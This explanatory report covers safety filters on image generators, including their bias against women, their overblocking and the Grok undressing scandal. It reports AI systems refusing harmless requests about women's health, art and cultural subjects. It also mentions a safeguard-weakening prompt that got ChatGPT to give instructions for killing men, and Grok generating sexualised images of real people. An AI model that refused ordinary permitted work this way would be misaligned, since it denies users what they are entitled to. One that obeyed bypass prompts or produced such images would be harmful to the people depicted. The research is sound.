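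Blocking a picture leaves the user with nothing, even if the request was innocent. DALL-E 3 could instead generate the picture again, using the classifier to steer the denoising steps away from sexual content. With this method, prompts designed to bring out unrequested sexual images still produced them at a rate of 0.7 percent.

### OpenAI's results with all the layers together

Images 2.5 has two models, the more detailed Sunburst and the faster Flare. In the September 2026 tests, Sunburst gave a safe picture for 77.0 percent of hostile prompts. The system blocked 21.9 percent and would have shown a harmful picture for 1.09 percent. That last rate was 1.41 percent for Flare and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. The table gives Sunburst's results for categories other than sexual content and violence.

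| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Wrongdoing is the weakest category, by a wider margin than the last column suggests. Among prompts that did not end in a safe picture, the system failed to stop 22 percent of those for wrongdoing, compared with 4 percent for violence and 0.6 percent for sexual content. A forged document or a diagram of a crime can look ordinary, which may be why FVH-Bench also found that commercial systems rarely refuse such requests.

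Despite the perfect score for extremism, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 percent, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often these filters refuse harmless requests. The results apply to version 2.5. Version 2.6 followed in November and has a separate card in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*.

The closest comparison for Google is the independent test by Ma and colleagues, in which Nano Banana Pro returned a harmful picture for about 48 percent of toxic prompts. The test used different prompts and a different standard of harm from OpenAI's, so comparing the results doesn't show which company has better filters.

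Determined users still get past the filters of current commercial systems, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

### Five open models without external filters

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an October 2026 study, measures what is left without those outer layers. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, of the Greek research centre CERTH, used a language model to rewrite captions of news photographs as prompts for gore, sexual content, hate speech, harmful stereotypes or self-harm. They wanted to know what someone with an ordinary gaming computer and no special skill could produce, so they didn't adjust the prompts to get around any particular model's defences.

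The tests covered three standard models and two community variants, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, whose makers advertise them as able to produce sexual content. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four votes for each. The table counts a picture as harmful if it showed even a mild form of the harm requested in the prompt.

| Prompts | AbsoluteReality | Juggernaut-XL | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion XL | All five |
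|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% | 89.2% |
| Sexual content | 54% | 50% | 66% | 36% | 32% | 47.6% |
| Hate speech | 32% | 36% | 62% | 70% | 28% | 46.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 46% | 40% | 36% | 66% | 34% | 43.6% |
| Self-harm | 4% | 28% | 60% | 58% | 22% | 34.5% |

In every category, at least 96 percent of the pictures generated from the original news captions were safe, so nearly all of the harmful pictures came from the rewritten prompts.

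Gore prompts also produced the most severe pictures. The raters called 47 percent of the pictures from gore prompts extreme, compared with 6 percent of those from sexual prompts. Treating mild pictures as safe would lower the unsafe rate only to 85 percent for gore, but from 46 to 28 percent for hate speech.

The raters found more sexual content in pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a standard model, than in those from either community variant, although the study's summary describes the variants as especially prone to it. Comparing Juggernaut-XL with Stable Diffusion XL, the model it was built from, is a fairer test of the community training's effect. The raters found sexual content in 50 percent of the variant's pictures and 32 percent of the original's. With only 50 pictures from each, chance could explain that difference, but OpenAI's moderation tool, applied to a much larger set, flagged 33 percent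 of Juggernaut-XL's pictures and 11 percent of the original's. Together, these results make it likely that the extra training increased sexual content.

The same tool flagged only 10 percent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures from sexual prompts, although human raters had objected to 66 percent of the sample. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev's pictures were less explicit and the tool reacted mainly to the most explicit ones. Ranking models by the tool's results would have put FLUX.1-dev last for sexual content instead of first.

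Harmful pictures were often unconvincing as photographs. The raters considered 31 percent of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures clearly realistic, compared with 63 percent of its safe ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they considered under 2 percent of the harmful pictures clearly realistic. An unrealistic picture can still degrade the person it shows, but it is less useful as fake evidence.

All eight raters had a Greek cultural background. They agreed more about gore and sexual content than about hate speech and stereotypes, so the results for the first two are more reliable. The prompts were deliberately extreme, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

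### What the moderation tools missed

The team used the human ratings to test three automated tools that a website might use to screen pictures: OpenAI's public moderation tool, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows how many of the harmful pictures each tool missed at a threshold of 0.5.

| Harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 31% | 37% | 63% |
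| Sexual content | 70% | 29% | 80% |
| Self-harm | 85% | 35% | 42% |
| Hate speech | 96% | 93% | 44% |
| Stereotypes | 92% | 100% | 68% |

The design of the OpenAI and ShieldGemma tools partly explains the results for hate speech and stereotypes. Neither tool has a specific category for these, so the team used each tool's highest score across the categories it does have. These tools can't replace a person in judging whether a picture demeans a group, and their makers didn't build them for that purpose.

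OpenAI's tool and Rekognition differ on sexual content largely because OpenAI's tool flags pictures less readily. The published figures imply that the sample held about 180 sexual pictures. Rekognition caught about 130 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 others, while OpenAI's tool caught 56 and wrongly flagged one. OpenAI's tool was still good at telling the pictures apart. Given one sexual picture and one other picture chosen at random, it would score the sexual one higher 92 percent of the time. For self-harm the figure was 95 percent, even though the tool missed 85 percent of those pictures.

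A website could therefore catch many more harmful pictures by lowering the threshold on OpenAI's tool, but it would also block more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work for stereotypes, because all three tools ranked pictures no better than chance on these.

These misses came from public tools, not from ChatGPT's own filters. ChatGPT Images uses a separate safety model that can consider the prompt as well as the picture. The public tools matter most to websites that receive pictures made elsewhere, often with no record of the prompt.

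The study also tested software that tries to recognise AI-generated pictures. Detectors trained only on everyday scenes became less certain as the content became more extreme. One of them, SPAI, gave safe AI-made pictures an average score of 88 percent and extreme ones 80 percent. A version further trained on social media pictures, including explicit ones, gave the extreme pictures 97 percent. Leaving explicit material out of training may therefore weaken a detector on the pictures that could do the most damage.

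### Why violence is harder to filter than nudity

Extreme gore isn't especially hard to recognise. In one study, two of the three moderation tools caught a larger share of the violent pictures than of the sexual ones, and human raters agreed equally well about both. But the study used prompts for mutilation and dismemberment, and most decisions about violence concern milder pictures.

A company can use a simple rule for nudity, such as blocking every image with visible genitals, whatever else is in the scene. This rule blocks relatively few legitimate requests, such as those for medical drawings and classical art. This approach would explain why ChatGPT Images 2.5 blocked most hostile sexual prompts but answered most of the violent ones with a picture that OpenAI considered safe.

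No clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable violence, so the company has to decide how much injury is too much. Recognizing violence often depends on how the figures in an image relate to each other. A raised hand may be a greeting or the start of a blow, and blood on a shirt may come from an assault, a nosebleed or a Halloween costume. Judgments by ImageGuard, the judge model from T2ISafety, matched people's much less often for violence than for sexual content.

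Removing violence from the training data would also limit a model more than removing pornography would. Pornography is a fairly separate body of material, but violence appears throughout news photography, history and film. A model trained without it would be worse at harmless requests, such as a picture of a medieval siege.

Some of the gap comes from developers' priorities instead. The makers of Stable Diffusion's safety checker could have stored concepts for gore, and even a few would have stopped some of the worst pictures. A company can also choose a simpler rule for a particular audience. A product for young children could block all blood and weapons, but it would then have to refuse most requests for knights and pirates.

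## Whose harmless images do filters block?

In several tests, filters for sexual images wrongly removed more pictures of women than of men. The size of the gap depends heavily on the classifier and the pictures. One classifier flagged harmless web photographs of women 28 times as often as those of men, while Stable Diffusion's checker showed almost no difference on everyday scenes. Smith and colleagues call it "censorship bias" when filters suppress some identities or cultures more than others. Most of the gender measurements come from systems released between 2022 and 2024. Tests of newer systems usually sort refusals by topic, not by who would have appeared in the picture.

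### What filtering did to DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after using classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content. In 2022, the company reported that this filtering had an unexpected side effect.

To build the classifiers, staff defined each category and collected a few hundred pictures that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't. To reduce false positives, they set the threshold so low that a classifier caught nearly every harmful picture, and had people label the pictures it flagged, most of which were harmless. To find harmful pictures the classifiers missed, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful pictures these tended to miss, and searched the rest of the collection for similar ones.

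For the final run, OpenAI chose a filter threshold that favoured recall, reasoning that it would be easier to teach a model more later than to remove something it had already learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of the removed pictures didn't break the content policy.

OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier image model. It trained two copies with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it showed almost only men, while the unfiltered copy showed more men than women.

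OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent. OpenAI suggested that web pictures may show women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. The word counts can't distinguish between these causes.

The average loss seems too small to explain the result for chief executives. If women appeared in 25 of every 100 training pictures of chief executives, removing 14 percent of the pictures of women and 6 percent of those of men would lower women's share only to about 23 percent. Perhaps the filter removed unusually many pictures of female executives, or the model amplified a small change. OpenAI didn't publish how many images the comparison used, so chance may have contributed too.

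### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, so two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training error for every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

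With real data, nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture have become too rare. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections, and had it guess where each picture came from. The weight of a picture x is

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Pictures like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered collection as of the filtered one.

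The formula gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one, so a dog picture has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection and gets a weight of 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75, half as much.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. All the remaining pictures passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI wanted one that recognised only broad categories, so it used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model.

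When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples the company had found. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values. However, reweighting only corrects the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model already showed more male chief executives than female ones, and a perfectly corrected model would do the same. Reweighting also can't bring back a type of picture that the filter removed completely.

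In 2023, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for DALL-E 3, which also let it keep more training data. It gave no new word counts, so the effect on the share of women in the data is unknown. By default, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures tended to look white, young and female, which OpenAI described as similar to DALL-E 2's defaults. A system can therefore show mostly women even if a filter removes more women than men from its training data. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to specify a wider range of people.

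### Three classifiers and 22,700 harmless photographs

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on photographs that should all have passed. Other researchers had used the first to clean the RedCaps image dataset. LAION supplied the second with LAION-5B so that users could filter the collection themselves. The third was the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

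The photographs came from two existing collections. Google had gathered one automatically from the web, and the other, MSCOCO, shows everyday scenes and objects. Human annotators had already labelled the perceived gender of the people in the photographs. Leu and colleagues left out those that showed both women and men.

The last column of the table gives women's share of the pictures that pass a filter, if 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men go in.

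| Classifier | Photographs | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Female share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | Web | 18.53% | 0.66% | 45.1% |
| LAION's classifier | Everyday scenes | 5.12% | 0.80% | 48.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Web | 5.55% | 4.11% | 49.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Everyday scenes | 1.25% | 1.24% | 50.0% |
| RedCaps network | Web | 1.25% | 0.21% | 49.7% |
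| RedCaps network | Everyday scenes | 0.83% | 0.24% | 49.9% |

On the web photographs, LAION's classifier would leave 8,147 pictures of women and 9,934 of men, so the female share would fall from 50 to about 45 percent. Stable Diffusion's checker would leave 9,445 pictures of women and 9,589 of men, a female share of 49.6 percent. These changes are small compared with the stereotypes in the image models, which often show almost no women in some jobs. But the female share is a poor measure of what an individual loses, because a photographer who put harmless portraits of women through LAION's classifier could lose almost one in five.

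The gap for Stable Diffusion's checker on web photographs is probably not due to chance, but it disappeared on everyday scenes. The checker also flagged 1.12 percent of a control set of pictures without people, nearly the same as its rate for people in everyday scenes. Some of its false alarms were for sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The other two classifiers flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

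### Do the classifiers react to women or to how they appear?

Differences between the photographs of women and men may explain part of the gender gap. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues labelled the people in the web pictures in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023). They found that 43 percent of the women were posing, compared with 21 percent of the men, while about 27 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women were doing sports. If posed pictures look more like pornography than sports pictures do, a classifier could flag more women without responding to gender itself.

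Leu and colleagues found signs that the classifiers also respond to gender. They mapped which parts of a picture most influenced its score. For LAION's classifier, these were mainly faces, especially women's. In one picture, it reacted to a woman's face even though the man next to her showed much more skin. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had features or clothes that people associate with women. All three classifiers also reacted to people eating, possibly because their mouths were open or because such pictures are often close-ups.

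Harmless images of people with lighter skin had higher false positive rates than those of people with darker skin. On the web photographs, the rates were 8.4 percent for lighter skin and 1.9 percent for darker skin with LAION's classifier, and 5.2 and 1.6 percent with Stable Diffusion's checker. The collection had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and Leu and colleagues advise caution about this result. They didn't break the rates down by skin tone and gender together, so a higher proportion of women among the lighter-skinned people could account for some of the difference.

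The audit measured only false positives. Leu and colleagues decided against testing recall because they had no reliable set of NSFW images and saw ethical problems with downloading one. A classifier with a low false-positive rate in the table may therefore miss a lot of pornography. The researchers consider filters necessary and want them to work equally well for everyone.

### Children's pictures

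Only the web photographs had age labels. The table shows the percentage of harmless pictures that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–29 | Ages 30–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| RedCaps network | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Stable Diffusion's checker had by far its highest flagging rate for children, while LAION's classifier had its highest rate for people aged 15 to 29. The paper's discussion mixes up the two and wrongly says that LAION's classifier flagged children most often.

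The 9.1 percent is 68 of 745 pictures. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. Part of the checker's high rate may be deliberate, since it is stricter with pictures that seem to show children. This is easier to defend for an image generator than for a website where parents share photographs, because a generator that lets an abusive picture through has created it, while a user who gets a false alarm loses one picture and may have to try again.

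### Generated pictures are harder to audit

Generated pictures of women may be more sexual than those of men, so a filter that blocks them more often isn't necessarily making an error. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing filters on real photographs that they know to be harmless.

Garcia and colleagues used the captions of 4,614 web photographs as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the safety checker flagged 36 of the resulting images. Women appeared in 35 percent of the original photographs but accounted for 51.6 percent of the flagged cases. That percentage is consistent with only 16 of 31 cases with a clear gender, and chance alone would produce at least 16 about 4 or 5 percent of the time. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the model had made more sexual pictures from the captions about women or the checker had been stricter with images of women.

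Google researchers ran a larger test, described in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They wrote or collected 10,226 prompts, more than half intended to cause harm, and generated four images for each, or 40,904 in total. They had removed as much sexual and violent material as they could from the diffusion model's training data. Software labelled the perceived gender of the people in the images.

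The team first used entropy to measure how evenly the images were divided by gender.

| Prompts | Entropy | More common gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gender not stated | 0.31 | Men |
| Intended to produce sexual images | 0.24 | Women |
| Intended to produce violent images | 0.25 | Men |

The team seems to have calculated these numbers with base-10 logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.30 for an even split between two genders, rather than 1 bit. That would fit the modest gap of 11.5 percentage points the team reported for prompts without a stated gender. On the same scale, 0.24 and 0.25 correspond to splits of roughly three to one. A developer who increased the number of women everywhere would make the sexual images even more one-sided. Hao and colleagues suggest checking the balance for each prompt instead. If eight of ten images showed men, for example, the system could discard three of the eight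 and generate replacements until the numbers were equal.

The team's filter blocked the 5 percent of images with the highest scores for sexual content, which set the threshold at only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the threshold was so low, many of the blocked images were probably harmless, although nobody checked them individually.

### Two tests of the same filter

Hao and colleagues defined two ways for a filter to be fair. The first, equal treatment, sets a limit d on the difference between failure rates for prompts that don't state a gender and prompts that do:

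r(gender not stated) − r(gender stated) ≤ d

Here r is the share of images that fail to reach the user. For example, "a CEO" shouldn't fail much more often than "a female CEO". The second, counterfactual fairness, compares the rate of harmful images for a prompt x with the rate for a version x′ that changes only the gender:

r(x) − r(x′) ≤ e

In the experiments, the team tested equal treatment differently from this definition. It used neutral prompts and compared how many of the resulting images of women and of men the filter blocked. For counterfactual fairness, it compared prompts that asked for women with prompts that asked for men.

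| Comparison | Women: blocked | Men: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Images from neutral prompts | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| All prompts that state a gender | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The same filter looks unfair to women in the first comparison, neutral in the second and, if anything, stricter with men in the third. The team considered the last two results fair because the gaps were within 1 percentage point, but the gap for the matched pairs was 1.2 points.

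The comparisons can give conflicting results because neutral prompts leave the choice of gender to the model. Suppose a filter blocks 1 percent of office pictures and 10 percent of beach pictures, regardless of who is in them, and a model makes 1,000 pictures of each setting from neutral prompts.

| Scene | Women | Men | Women blocked | Men blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 300 | 700 | 3 | 7 |
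| Beach | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 73 (7.3%) | 37 (3.7%) |

The filter blocks twice as many harmless images of women as of men because the model puts more women on beaches. If the prompts state the gender and ask for equal numbers of women and men in each scene, the filter blocks 5.5 percent of the harmless images of each group.

The choice of scenes may have mattered in Google's test as well. The matched prompts named an occupation and a location, as in "a female lawyer walks in a restaurant". Chakraborty and colleagues found a gap between women and men in revealing clothes, but it disappeared when the prompt named a job. A test that uses only prompts with occupations could therefore miss the pictures where a filter is most likely to treat women and men differently.

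The neutral-prompt comparison is closer to what many users experience, since people often leave gender out, but the matched comparison is better for telling whether the filter or the model's choice of scenes is responsible. Hao and colleagues recommend that developers choose thresholds that limit both explicit images and the gap between groups. Their numbers describe an experimental model from 2023, and the researchers don't report how many images the 4.8 and 3.1 percent are based on.

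### Stable Diffusion became safer and more stereotyped

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion. To test safety, the researchers generated ten images with each version for each of 1,334 risky prompts, most of them sexual. To test gender bias, they generated 50 images with each version for each of ten occupations and ten descriptions, such as "emotional person". They measured gender imbalance by mean absolute deviation, which runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a single gender.

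| Measure | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Gender imbalance, occupations | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| Gender imbalance, descriptions | 0.391 | 0.357 | 0.411 |
| Cooks shown as men | 55% | 72% | 100% |

The share of unsafe images fell by almost half, while the gender imbalance for occupations came close to its maximum. Version XL generated only one gender for eight of the ten occupations: men for chefs, cooks, chief executives, pilots, firefighters and taxi drivers, and women for nurses and flight attendants.

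These results fit what happened with DALL-E 2, but they don't prove that filtering caused the bias. OpenAI compared two copies of a model that differed only in their training data. Stable Diffusion's versions also differ in other ways. For example, XL's denoising network is about three times as large as those of earlier versions. XL's makers haven't said how they filtered its data. Only the update from 1.5 to 2.1 definitely added a filter for adult content, and the imbalance for descriptions fell in that update. "Emotional person" changed from 87 percent women to 82 percent men, which a loss of women from the data might help explain, but "attractive person" became more balanced.

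The reported safety improvement also covers only sexual content, because the team labelled the images with Stable Diffusion's own checker, which looks for nothing else. Two of the researchers inspected images from prompts for violent, disturbing, hateful and political content and found similar levels of unsafe material in every version.

### Art, women's health and blocked words

Filters can also block pictures of ordinary subjects. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing). The systems blocked or altered the results of 24 percent of the 805 attempts. All the prompts returned thousands of results on Google's image search.

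Prompts about reproduction and women's health were among the most consistently refused. Only two of the ten, about menopause and gender transition, got through every system without restrictions. Four of the five systems refused "a breastfeeding baby" before generating anything. DALL-E 3 returned two incorrect images of a person giving birth, and the other systems returned none. Midjourney rejected the prompt about menstruation, while the other systems blocked the images after checking them.

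Two systems classified their own pictures of "an obese person" as NSFW, and two did the same with pictures of a person with severe acne. Four systems blocked prompts about anorexia and syphilis, and three blocked a portrait of a victim of sexual abuse. Someone making a health leaflet or a support group's website might need any of these pictures.

Every system refused every art prompt that contained "nude" or a related word, including one for an image of visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. But Stability AI's models and Midjourney produced nudity when asked to reinterpret Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* or Michelangelo's *David*, and usually let the images through, so the checks on finished images were apparently less strict than the checks on words. DALL-E 3 was stricter, restricting 83 percent of the prompts for artistic nudity.

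Riccio and colleagues also see gender bias in which jobs the systems allowed. All except Midjourney refused "a pole-dancer", but none refused "a mafia boss" or "an assassin". This comparison mainly shows that the filters treated sex more strictly than crime. A better test for gender bias would pair a female pole dancer with a male one, or a breastfeeding mother with another medical subject that shows a man's bare chest. The researchers tried each prompt only once per system, so a single refusal could be due to chance.

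*Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* directly compares gender words, though for text rather than images. The study used a prompt designed to weaken ChatGPT's safeguards and asked for instructions for various acts, 30 times each. ChatGPT complied with 67 of 120 sexual or violent requests about men and 8 of 120 about women. It answered "to kill a man" 24 of the 30 times but never answered "to kill a woman".

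These requests weren't harmless, so the refusals about women don't count as overblocking. The failure was that ChatGPT complied with requests about men. But if a filter reacts this strongly to the word "woman", it might also refuse harmless prompts about women more often. The study's small image test didn't find such a difference, because ChatGPT refused all requests for nudity. The tests date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model and its image system.

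### Newer tests of overblocking

The closest follow-up to the 2024 classifier audit is *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which ran an NSFW detector on generated images and compared the results by gender and race. It aimed to measure how often models sexualise women, so it treated the detector's output as evidence about the images. But a high rate for women could also come from errors in the detector, which dates from 2018. No published study seems to have repeated the audit with the filters in current commercial systems. This would be difficult for outsiders, who can't run those filters separately on images of their choice.

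Larger benchmarks now measure refusals of harmless prompts. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in Minecraft. They kept 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including violence, sexual content and privacy, and turned some into 1,785 harmful versions for comparison.

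Systems that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. This somewhat overstates the unavoidable trade-off, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a safe response. A system that refused more prompts at random would score as safer on the harmful prompts while refusing more of the harmless ones. A better filter would refuse more of the harmful prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones.

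Refusal rates depended heavily on the software around a model. For harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, DALL-E 3 refused 88 percent through ChatGPT but only 7.5 percent through OpenAI's developer interface. Google's Imagen 3 refused 36 percent, FLUX 1.1 Pro 14.5 percent at its strictest setting, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large none. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that another model tended to refuse. Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the prompts meant.

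OVERT sorts prompts by type of harm, so it isn't designed to show whether filters block images of women more often than images of men. Cheng and colleagues do mention that Google's Gemini reportedly refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar ones for other groups.

*CuRe* (2025) provides some evidence from prompts about cultural subjects around the world. DALL-E 3 produced images for about 98 percent of the prompts about food and fashion, 79 percent of those about art and only 34 percent of those about people. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older system that checks only the finished image, produced images for 99 percent of the prompts about people. DALL-E 3's low rate is therefore unlikely to be due to sexual content in the pictures, and more likely to be due to its checks on prompts.

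Commercial systems in 2026 still differ greatly in how often they fail to return an image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a September test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, compared with 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 failed on 44 percent of the prompts about race, 30 percent of those about religion and 19 percent of those about professions. Some of the benchmark's prompts contain stereotypes, which a company may have good reason to refuse. But the system also refused neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women.

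Such refusals also distort measurements of bias. If a system refuses nearly half of the prompts about race, its bias score covers only the rest, so it isn't directly comparable to the score of a system that answered them all.

GPT Image 2 can still overblock, despite its low rate. In October, *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, recorded the model refusing to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the models in that test, some refusals disappeared when the researchers repeated the request, and others when they added that the content was fictional.

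## Should image generators be filtered, and who should set the rules?

A filter strict enough to stop most harmful pictures will also block some harmless ones. Whether to use it depends on which harms it prevents and whom its mistakes harm. The case for filtering is strongest for realistic sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, and much weaker for gore or nudity involving invented adults. The best-known failure to filter came in the winter of 2025–26, when xAI's chatbot Grok edited photographs on the social media platform X to make the people in them appear undressed.

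### What happened with Grok

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI also owned, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, users began flooding the account with requests to edit photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

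The Grok scandal was mainly about photo editing, although Grok also generates images from text alone. When a user supplies a photograph of someone, the resulting image shows a real and often recognisable person. Audits with neutral prompts can't detect this kind of misuse, because they give the system only text.

The New York Times (in the article by Conger and colleagues) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Musk had sued the center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January.

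| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What was counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both the center and the newspaper used AI models to label the images, and the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand. The center's total is higher partly because it included men and children. Its definition was also broad, counting images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The center did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according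 to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so its estimate of three million images is not a count of victims.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes these images as child sexual abuse material, though some may not meet the legal definition because the center's criteria included swimwear.

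The women in the pictures included actresses, musicians, influencers and ordinary users of X. Some pictures showed them covered in fluids or holding sex toys. The Guardian reported that users also asked Grok to add blood and bruises to photographs of women. Most tests of image generators treat sexual and violent content as separate categories, but these users combined the two to humiliate the same person.

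X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, and the app reportedly continued to undress real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

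### Testing the case for filtering

Supporters of filtering argue that people receive harmful images they didn't ask for, that the people depicted suffer harm without consenting, that AI makes such images cheap and fast to produce, and that blocking an image beforehand works better than removing it afterwards.

Image generators produce harmful images that nobody requested, such as the blood-spattered picture of a person venting frustration. But companies don't publish how often this happens in ordinary use, so the size of the problem is unknown. Unrequested images also justify only mild filtering. If a user asks for a picnic and gets a suggestive picture, the system should generate a new image instead of refusing, because the user still wants the picnic. Nor are unrequested images a reason to stop an adult who asks for a gory picture and knows what to expect.

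The harm to real people who are depicted is much clearer. This argument doesn't apply to invented adults, so anyone who wants to block sexual or violent pictures of them has to show that the pictures harm viewers or women as a group. The experiments on viewers' attitudes described earlier can't settle that, because they used pictures of people in ordinary jobs.

Grok is good evidence for the claim about speed. The center's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 40 times that number of sexualised images of women in nine days, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a video takes more work than a picture. People could fake nudes long before AI, but it took skill or a visit to a specialised site. Grok required only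 a short message on a platform they already used. The drop after X began charging for the feature suggests that even a small obstacle discourages many people, although the public outcry may also have reduced demand.

Blocking images beforehand spares victims from having to discover them and complain. A platform that removes every reported image within two days still leaves time for others to copy it. At the rate the New York Times estimated, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualised images of women in those two days.

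But removal has the advantage that whoever handles a complaint knows the person depicted objects. A filter can't distinguish a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit from a stranger who found her picture online, because both submit the same photograph and the same words. Removal also works on pictures made with unfiltered software. So blocking is better for clear abuse, but it can't replace removal.

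### What the law requires of generators and platforms

US federal law on these images concentrates on publication and removal. The EU now also requires the makers of image generators to prevent them.

| | Companies that supply generators | Platforms that host images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty to filter under the Take It Down Act | Must remove a reported intimate image and known identical copies within 48 hours |
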